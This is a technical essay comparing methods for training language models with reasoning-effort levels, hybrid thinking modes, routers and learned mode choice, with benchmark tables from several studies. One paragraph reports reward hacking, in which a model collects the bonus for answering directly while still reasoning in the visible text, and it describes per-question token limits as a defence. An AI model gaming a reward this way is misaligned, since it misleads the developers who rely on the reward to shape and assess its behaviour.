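Moonshot's method for Kimi K3 sets a token limit instead of penalising every token. The developers estimate a token budget for each training problem. On a simple task with a checkable answer, a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, but any response over the budget earns −1. In the debugging example, a budget of 12,000 tokens leaves the 10,000-token trace unpenalised, so it scores higher, 0.85 to 0.70. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, the same trace earns −1 even when the fix is correct, so a wrong answer within the limit scores better than a right one outside it. The model therefore has a strong incentive to stay within the budget, but no reason to save tokens when it is already under the limit.

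Moonshot trained the max-effort version first, with a generous budget, and then lowered the budget for the high-effort and low-effort versions. It trained all three versions for each of three areas: general tasks, general agents and coding agents. It then distilled the resulting nine specialists into one model.

Moonshot found with an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, that training under a fixed token budget can leave a model unable to benefit from more tokens later. Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between training with and without a budget, and applies the budget to a problem only once the model solves that problem often enough. In a test on the related K2 Thinking model, Toggle cut output by 25 to 30% with little change in scores.

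Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling without separate specialists, by putting an effort value in the system message of each training sample and adjusting the penalty per token to match. Raschka's *inkling architecture benchmark notes* reports that the model was first fine-tuned on synthetic data from other open models, and that reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million sampled attempts, used most of the post-training computation. A continuous scale avoids training and merging one model per level, but the model has to learn what a value such as 0.8 means from nearby values.

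NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra's medium reasoning level on traces that gpt-oss-120b generated at medium effort. About 2.5% of the prompts in its later reinforcement learning also used that level. To prepare the model for hard limits on reasoning length, NVIDIA cut traces off at random points and kept the original answers. Qwen3 can handle such limits without training on truncated traces, so these examples may not be essential, though they give the model direct practice at answering from incomplete reasoning.

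A model trained on another model's traces also learns their length. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a study of code and mathematics, fine-tuned a student on 690 traces, with a median length of 89,000 tokens, from a 27-billion-parameter teacher at its xhigh setting. Halfway through the data, only 17% of the student's outputs compiled. With teacher and student both at medium effort, the median length of the student's traces still rose from 23,800 to 49,700 tokens within four updates. A learning rate three times smaller kept their length between 21,000 and 29,000 tokens.

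### Whether the two modes help or hurt each other

Qwen3's performance in thinking mode fell slightly, which raises the question of whether direct examples damage reasoning. Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) tested this in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, using a benchmark called Fusion Bench. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,500 hard problems with long traces, plus between 375 and 6,000 school problems with short solutions. They tried seven ratios of the two types and three schedules: thinking examples first, direct examples first, or the two interleaved. They tested each mode on its own set of 375 questions, with hard problems for thinking and school problems for direct answers.

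Averaged over the three schedules, the results at five of the ratios were:

| Direct examples added to 1,500 thinking examples | Thinking accuracy | Direct accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 375 | 22.4% | 68.5% |
| 750 | 21.6% | 69.6% |
| 1,500 | 19.2% | 68.3% |
| 3,000 | 18.9% | 68.7% |
| 6,000 | 19.9% | 70.1% |

Reasoning got worse as the number of direct examples increased, even though the number of thinking examples stayed the same. Most of the drop happened by the time the two sets were equal in size. The gain in direct mode was smaller and less regular. Across all configurations, the correlation between accuracy in the two modes was −0.58, so a linear fit accounts for about a third of the variation.

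The schedule mattered less on average. Interleaving scored highest in direct mode, at 69.5%, and tied for highest in thinking mode, at 20.8%, but the worst schedule trailed by only 0.8 points in direct mode and 0.6 in thinking mode, or two to three questions. The best order also varied between ratios. With equal amounts of data, training on direct examples last gave the lowest direct accuracy, 64.0%, but with four times as many direct examples, the same order gave the highest, 73.7%. This variation looks more like noise than a pattern developers should follow.

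The experiment has other limits. Qwen3-4B already had both modes, so Cao and colleagues adjusted an existing balance rather than creating one. They trained only a small set of added weights and used only mathematics. A larger set of direct examples also meant more training overall, which could itself have weakened the reasoning.

Lai and Nissim (2026), in *TACLer*, argue that the modes can help each other. They expect a model trained only on direct answers to make up for the missing reasoning trace by writing longer answers. A model also trained with traces, they argue, can compress its improved reasoning into a short answer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no length penalty. Training started with problems the model could at least finish within 8,000 tokens and added harder ones later.

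Their results on 500 competition problems (MATH500) and on AIME 2024 include a control trained only on direct answers:

| Training | Mode tested | MATH500 | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | Thinking | 81.2% | 4,856 | 27.7% | 12,306 |
| None (starting model) | Direct | 67.8% | 1,069 | 14.8% | 4,689 |
| First phase, direct only | Direct | 84.0% | 2,325 | 32.1% | 8,380 |
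| First phase, both modes | Direct | 82.0% | 1,472 | 25.6% | 5,882 |
| All phases, both modes | Direct | 88.2% | 2,532 | 39.6% | 6,056 |
| All phases, both modes | Thinking | 88.4% | 3,010 | 42.1% | 6,868 |

The control supports only part of the argument. Training on both modes kept direct answers shorter, but training on direct answers alone made them 6.5 points more accurate on AIME. For thinking mode, Lai and Nissim mainly compare their model with other teams' models, which followed different training schedules, so the benefit of adding training on direct answers is harder to isolate.

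By the end of training, direct answers on MATH500 had more than doubled in length and were only 16% shorter than responses in thinking mode. Much of the improvement in direct mode therefore probably came from reasoning in the visible answer, which is a drawback for developers who want cheap, short answers. The choice of training data affects how much reasoning leaks into direct answers.

The two studies' findings seem compatible because the training methods differed. Cao and colleagues had the model copy short solutions to easy problems, which teaches it to be brief even on harder questions where brevity may not suit. Lai and Nissim rewarded correct answers in both modes, so skills learned in one mode could carry over to the other. Both studies used small models and only mathematics, so they provide little evidence about a large coding model.

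Leaving a mode out of training can also make a model use more tokens in that mode. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5 models for translation, with thinking either on or off. When tested with thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with thinking off produced 145% more tokens than the one trained with thinking on. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the difference was 230%. Training with thinking on improved quality only marginally, so its main benefit was to limit the length of the reasoning traces.

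### Why a higher level can still lose

A lower penalty per token allows longer traces, but whether they help depends on the task. Suppose the model succeeds on a task 90% of the time with 2,000 tokens and 88% with 10,000, because it sometimes abandons a correct answer when it reasons for longer. With the high-effort λ from the earlier example, the expected rewards are 0.89 and 0.83. Training favours the short trace, but the model can only learn this if it can distinguish such tasks from similar ones where long traces help. Otherwise it will use the length that worked best on average. If λ is zero, the difference in expected reward shrinks to 0.02, which is easy to miss in a small group of sampled responses.

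A higher effort level can also do worse by chance. In the debugging example, high effort succeeds 85% of the time and low effort 70%. If the attempts are independent, low effort will succeed and high effort will fail in 0.70 × 0.15, or 10.5%, of paired runs. A single failure at a higher level is therefore weak evidence that the extra reasoning did harm.

More reasoning sometimes lowers average scores. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, the largest Qwen3 model averaged 95.0 in direct mode and 92.2 in thinking mode with a budget of 8,192 tokens. The Qwen team suspects that the reasoning trace interferes with retrieval. DeepSeek reports that the max effort level beats high on the most challenging tasks, but on MCPAtlas, a test of tool use, V4-Pro scored 74.2 at high and 73.6 at max. That gap is small enough to be noise, but the extra effort clearly didn't help there. Agents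 on longer tasks also have regressions, which are tasks they solve at a lower effort level but fail at a higher one.

A lower reasoning effort level may not produce a shorter trace. The teacher in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* wrote a median of 82,000 tokens at xhigh, 16,000 at medium and 20,000 at low. The figures for medium and low come from a pilot with 64 samples, in which the scores did not change significantly.

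## How cleanly the two modes separate

With thinking off, a hybrid model may still reason in its visible answer. This leakage uses tokens the user meant to save, but it often improves the answer.

### Reasoning in the visible answer

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AIME 2024 about a triangle inscribed in a circle. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B reasons in its trace and gives the correct answer, 113. In non-thinking mode the trace is empty, but the visible answer contains numbered steps and the words "Wait — this is not correct", and ends with an incorrect result, 51.

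They then ran the model in both modes on MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size with no thinking mode. They also counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which often appear when a model reconsiders something.

| Test | Model and mode | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words in all responses |
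|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, thinking | 92.8% | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 82.9% | 958 | 646 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.9% | 703 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.3% | 11,395 | 12,184 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-8B, thinking | 59.1% | 7,451 | 66,152 |
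| GPQA | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 47.9% | 1,365 | 616 |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.2% | 775 | 0 |

Switching to non-thinking mode cut the output by 64 to 82%, but the direct answers were still 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the older model's. Some of that difference may come from the two models' different training rather than from leakage. The prompt in the triangle example also includes the instruction "Please reason step by step", so the user had asked for some of the visible working.

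Reflection words were rare in non-thinking mode. The MATH500 total appears to cover about 5,000 responses, so there was one such word for every eight responses, compared with 17 per response in thinking mode.

A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, found much more leakage. It sorted responses from three sizes of Qwen3 into those with no reasoning, those with reasoning inside the trace, and those with "implicit" reasoning in the visible answer. Wang and colleagues report that it found implicit reasoning in 92 to 100% of non-thinking outputs. However, *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives the same figures as percentages of only the outputs that the word count had already flagged. On that reading, they don't measure how common leakage is overall.

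The later paper adds a control, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the judge found no reasoning in its answers. Those answers averaged 703 tokens on MATH500, so they presumably contained worked steps too. Worked solutions and leaked reasoning are hard to tell apart, and the percentages depend on how the judge distinguished them.

### Training choices that reduce leakage

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems to see which training choices matter. Their baseline used 80,000 examples, with roughly five thinking examples for every four direct ones. Each question appeared with both kinds of response, and the examples were in random order. These are the MATH500 results for the baseline and several variations:

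| Change from the baseline | Direct answers, average tokens | Direct accuracy | Thinking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,086 | 63.2% | 85.9% |
| 140,000 examples | 776 | 63.9% | 86.6% |
| Different questions for each mode | 885 | 56.1% | 86.6% |
| Two direct examples per thinking example | 761 | 66.8% | 84.7% |
| Thinking examples first, then the mixture | 640 | 51.9% | 85.9% |
| 140,000 examples, thinking examples first | 586 | 63.6% | 86.8% |

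More training data looks like the safest choice, because it shortened direct answers without making them less accurate. But the improvement didn't carry over well to other subjects. On GPQA, the model trained on 140,000 mathematics examples still averaged 4,583 tokens with thinking off.

Using different questions for the two modes also gave shorter answers. Wang and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable, which is true of their runs with 40,000 examples, but with 80,000 accuracy fell by seven points. When they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, answer length barely changed.

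A higher share of direct examples worked well on MATH500 but seems to have weakened reasoning on harder problems. On AIME 2024, accuracy in thinking mode fell from 27.7% in the baseline to 25.0% with two direct examples per thinking example, and to 20.6% with four. The total number of examples was fixed, so training also included fewer reasoning traces as the share of direct examples rose. The decline fits the findings of Cao and colleagues, who kept the number of traces constant and still found that adding direct examples hurt reasoning.

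Alibaba trained Qwen3 on thinking examples first. Wang and colleagues suggest that in a mixed dataset the long traces dominate the weight updates, which makes it harder to learn short answers. If the model could already reason, the mixture would only have to teach it when to do so. They call this the interference hypothesis and say they have not tested it. On smaller datasets, training in this order lowered direct accuracy by 11 points at 80,000 examples and 19 at 40,000.

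Their recommended recipe, in the last row, combines this order with the larger dataset. It cut direct answers from 1,086 to 586 tokens and reflection words from 5,917 to 522. More data alone accounts for about 310 of the 500 tokens saved. A second evaluation of the recipe found 1,535 reflection words in answers of almost the same length, so the count of reflection words is less stable than answer length.

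The recipe did much worse on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions on science and technology. Direct answers shrank from 2,014 to 957 tokens, but their accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%, below the 66.3% that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored before this training. Much of the baseline's accuracy on these questions evidently came from leaked reasoning.

### A hybrid against two single-mode models

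A fairer test of leakage compares models that differ only in their training data. Wang and colleagues trained three models from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to answer requests. They trained one on 80,000 thinking examples, one on 80,000 direct examples, and the hybrid on 80,000 of both kinds together.

With thinking on, the hybrid scored 86.1% on MATH500, almost the same as the thinking-only model's 86.7%. With thinking off, it wrote 2,971 tokens per answer, compared with 430 for the direct-only model, and used about 65,000 reflection words, while the direct-only model used none. It was also more accurate, scoring 77.4% against 53.1%. The thinking examples had changed how the model answered directly, in this case mostly for the better.

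The MATH500 comparison is more reliable than the AIME 2024 one, in which one entry is probably a copying error. For AIME 2024, the paper reports the same length and accuracy, to two decimal places, for the hybrid in non-thinking mode and the model trained with the recommended recipe. The hybrid's average of only 854 tokens seems to show much less leakage, but it may be the miscopied figure.

### Separate weights for each mode

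Training can only do so much if both modes use all the same weights. Wang and colleagues therefore gave each mode some weights of its own. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. Path-Lock Expert keeps a single attention part but has two feed-forward parts, F₀ for direct answers and F₁ for thinking. If h is the result of the attention part, the layer's output is

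h + Fᵣ(norm(h))

where norm rescales the numbers and r is 0 or 1. The last `/no_think` or `/think` flag in the prompt sets r for every layer and every token of the response. During training, a thinking example changes F₁ and the shared weights but leaves F₀ alone. The model needs about 1.67 times the storage of an ordinary one, but no more computation per token, because only one feed-forward part runs.

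The main test started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and used 54,000 examples, half of them direct. The comparison model was an ordinary hybrid trained with the group's earlier recipe on the same data. With thinking off, the results were:

| Test | Ordinary hybrid, accuracy | Average tokens | Path-Lock Expert, accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 35.3% | 8,665 | 44.7% | 4,101 |
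| MATH500 | 83.3% | 1,040 | 82.4% | 702 |
| GPQA | 46.0% | 2,514 | 45.9% | 736 |
| MMLU-STEM | 86.7% | 264 | 86.6% | 180 |

Here the answers got much shorter with little or no loss of accuracy, so at least some of the leaked reasoning had been useless. Thinking mode didn't get worse, scoring 61.3% on AIME 2024 compared with 60.0% for the ordinary hybrid. But the design didn't always shorten answers. On GPQA, a version built on Qwen2.5-7B wrote 3,857 tokens with thinking off, compared with 2,910 for the ordinary hybrid, and both scored 30.0%.

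Another experiment compared Path-Lock Expert with two separate models, one for each mode, all trained from the same base model. On MATH500, Path-Lock Expert's direct answers averaged 368 tokens and were 64.5% accurate, while the direct-only model's averaged 358 tokens and were 64.3% accurate. These similar results mean that the two modes were almost completely separate, and that the direct mode no longer gained any accuracy from the thinking examples.

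Even direct answers can depend heavily on written working. When Wang and colleagues retrained Path-Lock Expert on more condensed direct answers, its non-thinking accuracy fell from 80.8% to 64.3% on MATH500 and from 40.0% to 3.3% on AIME 2024. They ran this test to rule out that the gains came from imitating the style of the model that wrote the training answers, but the result also suggests that a model needs to write out some working for a hard problem, whether in its reasoning or in its answer.

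### Qwen's split and return

In July 2025, three months after releasing Qwen3, Alibaba took the most direct approach to separating the modes and trained a different model for each. "We decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode," the Qwen team wrote on X, adding that separate Instruct and Thinking models would give the best quality (VentureBeat, 2025). The 235-billion-parameter Instruct model came out on 21 July and its Thinking counterpart on 25 July, according to Willison's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507* (2025). A 30-billion-parameter pair followed within a week.

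Junyang Lin, who used to lead the Qwen team, explains the decision in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. Many business customers wanted fast, cheap and predictable answers for bulk work such as labelling text or extracting data. Training for that work rewards brevity and correct formatting, while training for hard problems rewards exploring alternatives at length. Lin says a merged model tends to be mediocre at both without carefully chosen data, with bloated reasoning and direct answers that are less reliable and more expensive. He admits the team "did not get everything right" in balancing the two.

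The new Instruct model was much better than the old hybrid with thinking off. VentureBeat reports that its LiveCodeBench score rose from 32.9 to 51.8 and that its score on AIME 2025 more than doubled. But better separation may not be the reason, because the smaller Instruct model turned out to reason at length in its answers. Figures from the two papers by Wang and colleagues allow a comparison of the 4-billion-parameter versions on AIME 2024:

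| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, thinking on | 61.7% | 11,596 |
| Hybrid, thinking off | 20.7% | 4,636 |
| Instruct-2507 | 63.3% | 9,932 |
| Instruct-2507 with `/no_think` added | 56.7% | 7,950 |

Instruct-2507, which is marketed as a non-thinking model, did about as well as the hybrid's thinking mode and wrote nearly as much. The lengths are only a rough guide, since another run of the hybrid with thinking off averaged 12,506 tokens. Instruct-2507 used only 296 tokens on the easier MMLU-STEM questions, so it seems to write at length mainly when a problem is hard.

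Other developers' models also reason within their answers. Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, an article in the newsletter The Kaitchup, describes several recent Instruct models that produce thousands of tokens of false starts and self-questioning on AIME problems. Marie built AIME-Instruct, which keeps the problems but changes the prompt and rules to discourage reasoning, and used it to compare models including Qwen3 Instruct, Ministral 3 and OLMo 3 under different token limits. Many relied on substantial reasoning in the answer, though the amount varied widely. Marie concludes that accuracy figures for such models are misleading unless testers also report the tokens used.

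Alibaba has since returned to hybrids with Qwen3.5. The 2-billion-parameter version answers directly by default, according to DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5 2B* page. The newer Qwen3.8-27B has a mode switch, according to Groq's *Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B* page, and LM Studio's *Qwen3.8 27B* page lists three effort levels for it, with thinking on by default. The flagship Qwen4-Max, launched in November 2026, also has effort levels. It matches its predecessor's performance with about 24% fewer tokens at xhigh effort and 35% fewer at high, according to the Chinese news report *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (杨, 2026).

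Lin says the team originally wanted a smooth range of effort that the model could eventually choose for itself, and these releases are closer to that. In the meantime, other developers had kept or moved towards the hybrid design. Lin mentions Anthropic, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's V3.1.

### What leakage costs and what it buys

Dividing average tokens by accuracy gives the number of tokens used per correct answer, which is one way to weigh the extra tokens against the extra accuracy. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B used about 1,160 tokens per correct answer with thinking off and 4,720 with it on. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used about 1,170, so the newer model's direct answers were longer but accurate enough to keep the ratio about the same. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B used about 16,900 tokens per correct answer with thinking off and 18,000 with it on. Turning thinking off therefore barely reduced the tokens used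 per correct answer, and it left three quarters of the answers wrong.

This calculation leaves out the effort of spotting wrong answers and the problem of reasoning that leaks into the answer. A program that expects a patch or a single label can easily discard a separate reasoning trace, but it may fail if the response begins with several paragraphs of reasoning. For bulk work of the kind Lin describes, a short, predictable answer may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

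Leakage also distorts estimates of how much reasoning helps. In the matched MATH500 experiment, turning thinking on raised the hybrid's accuracy by 9 points, while the thinking-only model outscored the direct-only model by 34 points. The 9-point gain is the right figure for a user deciding whether to turn thinking on in that hybrid, but it greatly understates the value of written reasoning because the hybrid was already writing out reasoning with thinking off.

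Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models answering mathematics and science questions, and the LiveCodeBench gain was reported without token counts. It is therefore largely unknown how much reasoning leaks into coding answers when thinking is off. An agent can also make up for a missing reasoning trace by taking more steps, so a team that turns thinking off to save money should compare total output tokens in the two modes on its own tasks. Marie also suggests capping output. If a model usually succeeds within about 10,000 tokens, a cap of 15,000 would stop attempts that would probably fail anyway, though Marie calls this a strong assumption.

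## Automatic choice of when to reason

A team that sends thousands of different requests a day can't choose a mode by hand for each one. It can prompt the model to choose, or use a router, a component that reads each request first and picks the mode or effort level. It can also start with a direct answer and switch to thinking if that answer shows signs of uncertainty. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) built all three methods for the same six models in *HRBench* and published their prompts and thresholds.

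### Prompt, router or second attempt

The prompted version adds a system prompt that tells the model to judge the difficulty itself. For Qwen3.5, the prompt asks for an empty or very brief trace on simple problems, key observations on medium ones and thorough reasoning on complex ones. The model then writes a trace of whatever length it chooses, followed by the answer, and nothing checks its judgement of difficulty. The typical failure is too little reasoning on a hard problem. A version trained to be brief sometimes summarised a solution of four or more steps instead of working through it. Small models may also follow the prompt poorly. Qwen3.5-2B averaged 29,200 tokens with the prompt, compared with 26,600 when thinking was simply left on.

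A router chooses the reasoning mode from the request alone. In HRBench, the model that will answer the request first makes this choice in a separate call, with thinking off and at most 256 tokens. It returns a label for full thinking, no thinking or a thinking budget of 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, and software then sends the request to the model in that mode. If the label is malformed, the software uses full thinking. Other routers use fixed rules or a small classifier.

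Routers tend to fail because a question's difficulty is a poor guide to whether reasoning will help. A question that is too hard in either mode looks the same as one that needs reasoning. On the science questions in GPQA, one router sent 93% to thinking mode and scored 52.0%, slightly below the 53.0% the model scored when it never used thinking mode.

The third method gets a complete direct answer first and looks for signs of doubt in it. One trigger is a list of words and phrases such as "wait", "perhaps" and "let me check". The other uses the model's token probabilities. For each token, software takes the 20 most likely options, rescales their probabilities p₁ to p₂₀ to add up to 1, and computes the normalised entropy

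H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₂₀ log p₂₀) / log 20

A token's entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when all 20 options are equally likely. For Qwen3.5, the software discards the answer and resubmits the prompt in thinking mode if at least three of the answer's tokens, or more than 5% of them, have an entropy above 0.10. The user pays for both attempts.

That threshold is very sensitive. A token on which the model splits 90% to 10% between two options scores 0.11, and three such tokens are enough to trigger a repeat. On Qwen3.5-9B the method averaged 21,200 tokens per question, close to the 21,900 that a direct answer and a thinking response take together, so it must have repeated nearly every question. The method can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting a wrong answer that the model gives with confidence. The bad `page_count` fix, a one-line instruction to remove the `+ 1`, might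 well set off neither trigger. Laddering avoids this problem by using an external check.

### AdaptThink: a bonus for answering directly

A model can also learn when to reason during training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, observed that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did about as well on the easier levels of MATH500 with an empty reasoning trace as with a full one. They therefore aimed to maximise the share of direct answers while keeping accuracy at least as high as the starting model's.

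They turned the accuracy condition into a penalty with a fixed weight. Dividing by that weight gives the advantage of a response y to a problem x:

A(x, y) = δ · D(y) + R(x, y) − R₀(x)

D is 1 for a direct answer and 0 for an answer with a reasoning trace. R is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. R₀ is the starting model's average score on the same problem, estimated from 16 attempts before training. The bonus δ, the inverse of the penalty weight, was 0.05 in the main experiment.

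On an easy problem, the starting model might succeed 90% of the time, and the model in training 88% of the time directly and 90% with a trace. With the 0.05 bonus for answering directly, the average advantage is 0.05 + 0.88 − 0.90 = 0.03 for direct answers and 0 for thinking, so training makes direct answers more likely. On a harder problem, the starting model might succeed 60% of the time, and the model in training 30% directly and 62% with a trace. The average advantage is then −0.25 for direct answers and 0.02 for thinking, so training makes thinking more likely. In effect, the model may give up as much as five percentage points of accuracy to skip a trace. Unlike a per-token penalty, the bonus is the same whether that trace would have taken 500 tokens or 20,000.

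At first, a reasoning model almost never skips its trace, so it would have no direct answers to learn from. Training therefore forces the first token of each response. For each problem, half the responses start with the marker that closes the trace, and the other half start with a common opening word such as "Alright". The update corrects for this forced split. After training, the model generates the first token itself, and that token determines whether it reasons first or answers directly.

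| Starting model | Test | Always thinking | Average tokens | AdaptThink | Average tokens | Share answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 79.0% | 978 | 83.1% | 480 | 86.9% |
| 1.5B | MATH500 | 80.6% | 4,887 | 82.0% | 1,782 | 76.8% |
| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 29.4% | 12,073 | 31.0% | 6,679 | 40.4% |
| 7B | GSM8K | 87.9% | 682 | 91.0% | 309 | 99.6% |
| 7B | MATH500 | 90.2% | 3,674 | 92.0% | 1,875 | 76.6% |
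| 7B | AIME 2024 | 53.5% | 10,306 | 55.6% | 8,599 | 6.3% |

The 7-billion-parameter model clearly learned to tell easy tests from hard ones. The accuracy gains are weaker evidence about the effect of choosing a mode, because they are measured against a model that had no further training. A rival method that penalised length but always kept the reasoning trace raised the smaller model's accuracy by an average of 2.0 points, almost as much as AdaptThink's 2.4, but cut length by only 25%, compared with AdaptThink's 53%.

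Some of the saving comes from shorter reasoning traces. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the smaller model answered only 16% of them directly but used 39% fewer tokens.

Raising δ shortens responses but lowers accuracy. With δ at 0, and so no bonus, the smaller model still answered half of MATH500 directly, and its average accuracy rose by 5.5 points. With δ at 0.1, response length fell by 64.5%, but accuracy dropped to 0.5 points below the starting model's. The penalty discourages a loss of accuracy but can't rule one out.

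### How a learned choice goes wrong

Without forced sampling, a model learning to choose among modes can end up using only one. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) calls this routing collapse. A single token determines the mode, so a mode that earns slightly more reward appears more often, is reinforced more and soon replaces the others.

Their own method has three modes: a quick answer, a short trace and a long one. The reward for a correct answer starts at 1.3 in the quick mode and 1.2 in the short mode, and falls with length in both. In the long mode it is always 1.0. The quick mode gives the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, the short mode up to about 3,000, and the long mode beyond that. Answers longer than 1,024 tokens in the quick mode or 3,000 in the short mode count as wrong, so hard problems still need the long mode. A further adjustment favours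 modes the model uses too little.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method cut the average response on MATH500 from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. An earlier two-mode version collapsed on Countdown, a number puzzle whose problems are all about equally hard. A model can learn when to reason only if its training set contains problems that vary in difficulty. A company whose requests are all of one kind may do just as well with a fixed setting.

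The model can also earn the bonus for a direct answer while still reasoning in the visible text. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) treats this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A common defence is a token limit on direct answers, but a single limit is too loose for easy questions and too tight for hard ones. The paper instead sets each question's limit from the length of the final solution in thinking-mode responses, excluding the reasoning trace. The problem was small in AdaptThink. Judged by words such as "wait", the share of direct answers with signs of reasoning rose from 0.9% to 4.2% in the larger model and barely changed in the smaller one.

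### HRBench on one model

AdaptThink and its rivals all used their own models and tests, which makes their results hard to compare. Ning and colleagues put the three strategies through the same five benchmarks: MATH500, AIME 2025, GPQA, LiveCodeBench and problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The results for Qwen3.5-9B without extra training were:

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces | Reported average | Average tokens |
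|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always thinking | 85.0% | 70.0% | 54.5% | 21.6% | 23.5% | 40.9% | 16,400 |
| Never thinking | 86.8% | 53.3% | 53.0% | 35.9% | 32.8% | 42.4% | 5,500 |
| Prompted choice | 85.4% | 80.0% | 63.1% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 47.6% | 12,400 |
| Router | 85.8% | 73.3% | 52.0% | 29.9% | 29.2% | 44.1% | 14,300 |
| Direct first, word trigger | 86.2% | 60.0% | 52.5% | 37.1% | 35.8% | 44.3% | 18,200 |
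| Direct first, entropy trigger | 84.8% | 63.3% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 32.2% | 45.8% | 21,200 |

Every average reported in the table is ten points too low, so the differences between methods are unaffected. For example, the five scores for always thinking average 50.9%, not 40.9%.

Prompted choice beat always thinking by 6.7 points and used 24% fewer tokens. Two of those points come from solving just three more of the 30 problems on AIME. The router looks weaker when compared with never thinking, which it beat by 1.7 points while using 2.6 times as many tokens.

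The best strategy depended on the subject. Prompted choice scored higher than always thinking in all three subjects, by 5.2 points in mathematics, 8.6 in science and 7.2 in code. The word trigger scored 4.4 points lower than always thinking in mathematics and 2.0 lower in science, but 13.9 higher in code. Ning and colleagues attribute the gain in code to trying an answer and then verifying it, but never thinking gained 11.8 points in code by itself, with 71% fewer tokens.

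They also implemented 12 published methods. The most accurate, RASC, generates several responses and selects among them. It averaged a reported 53.4% but used five times as many tokens as always thinking. Budget-Guidance set a target of about 512 reasoning tokens for every problem, regardless of difficulty. The model far exceeded that target, but it used about as many tokens as prompted choice and scored higher, at 51.4% compared with 47.6%. Much of the benefit of prompted choice may therefore come from shorter reasoning in general, not from choosing well which problems need reasoning.

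### What training added

Ning and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B for each strategy in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning used the shortest correct responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of better and worse responses. GRPO gave a correct answer a reward of 1 plus up to 0.5 for brevity. Each cell shows the reported average accuracy and tokens:

| Training | Prompted choice | Router | Direct first, entropy trigger |
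|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6%, 12,400 | 44.1%, 14,300 | 45.8%, 21,200 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.8%, 10,400 | 44.5%, 9,900 | 44.7%, 16,000 |
| DPO | 48.3%, 9,700 | 44.8%, 8,000 | 45.2%, 14,900 |
| GRPO | 47.9%, 8,500 | 44.6%, 5,000 | 44.9%, 14,100 |

Training mainly reduced token use, and the router benefited most. Training it with GRPO cut token use by 65% at about the same accuracy, even though the model that answered was unchanged.

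On AIME, the GRPO router averaged 7,100 tokens, well below the 12,800 for never thinking, which it could only achieve by giving most problems a small thinking budget. Its accuracy was 73.3% under all four regimes, and each of the other two strategies also has the same AIME score in every row, 80.0% for one and 63.3% for the other. Such uniform scores are surprising for models with different training, so the size of these savings needs confirmation.

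### Why thinking did so badly on code

In HRBench, Qwen3.5-9B solved fewer of the 167 LiveCodeBench problems with thinking on (36) than with it off (60). One possible reason is that long reasoning traces reached the output limit before the model wrote its program.

Responses were limited to 32,768 tokens. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 9B* page, a copy of the developer's instructions, recommends 81,920 for programming competitions. Ning and colleagues don't report how many responses were cut off, but because the average length was 16,100 tokens, at most 49% can have reached the limit. That is up to 82 problems, so cut-offs could easily account for the difference of 24.

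S1, a method that gave the reasoning trace a budget of 16,384 tokens, scored 43.7% on LiveCodeBench, twice the score of always thinking. It scored the same as always thinking on AIME and GPQA.

But cut-offs don't explain everything. AIME responses were even longer, averaging 23,100 tokens, and thinking still won there by 17 points. The entropy trigger's score of 43.1% on LiveCodeBench is even harder to explain, because it repeated nearly every question in thinking mode with the same prompt and limit. Keeping the first answer whenever the second was cut off would explain the score, but the paper describes no such fallback. The software may also have extracted or scored programs incorrectly in the always-thinking run.

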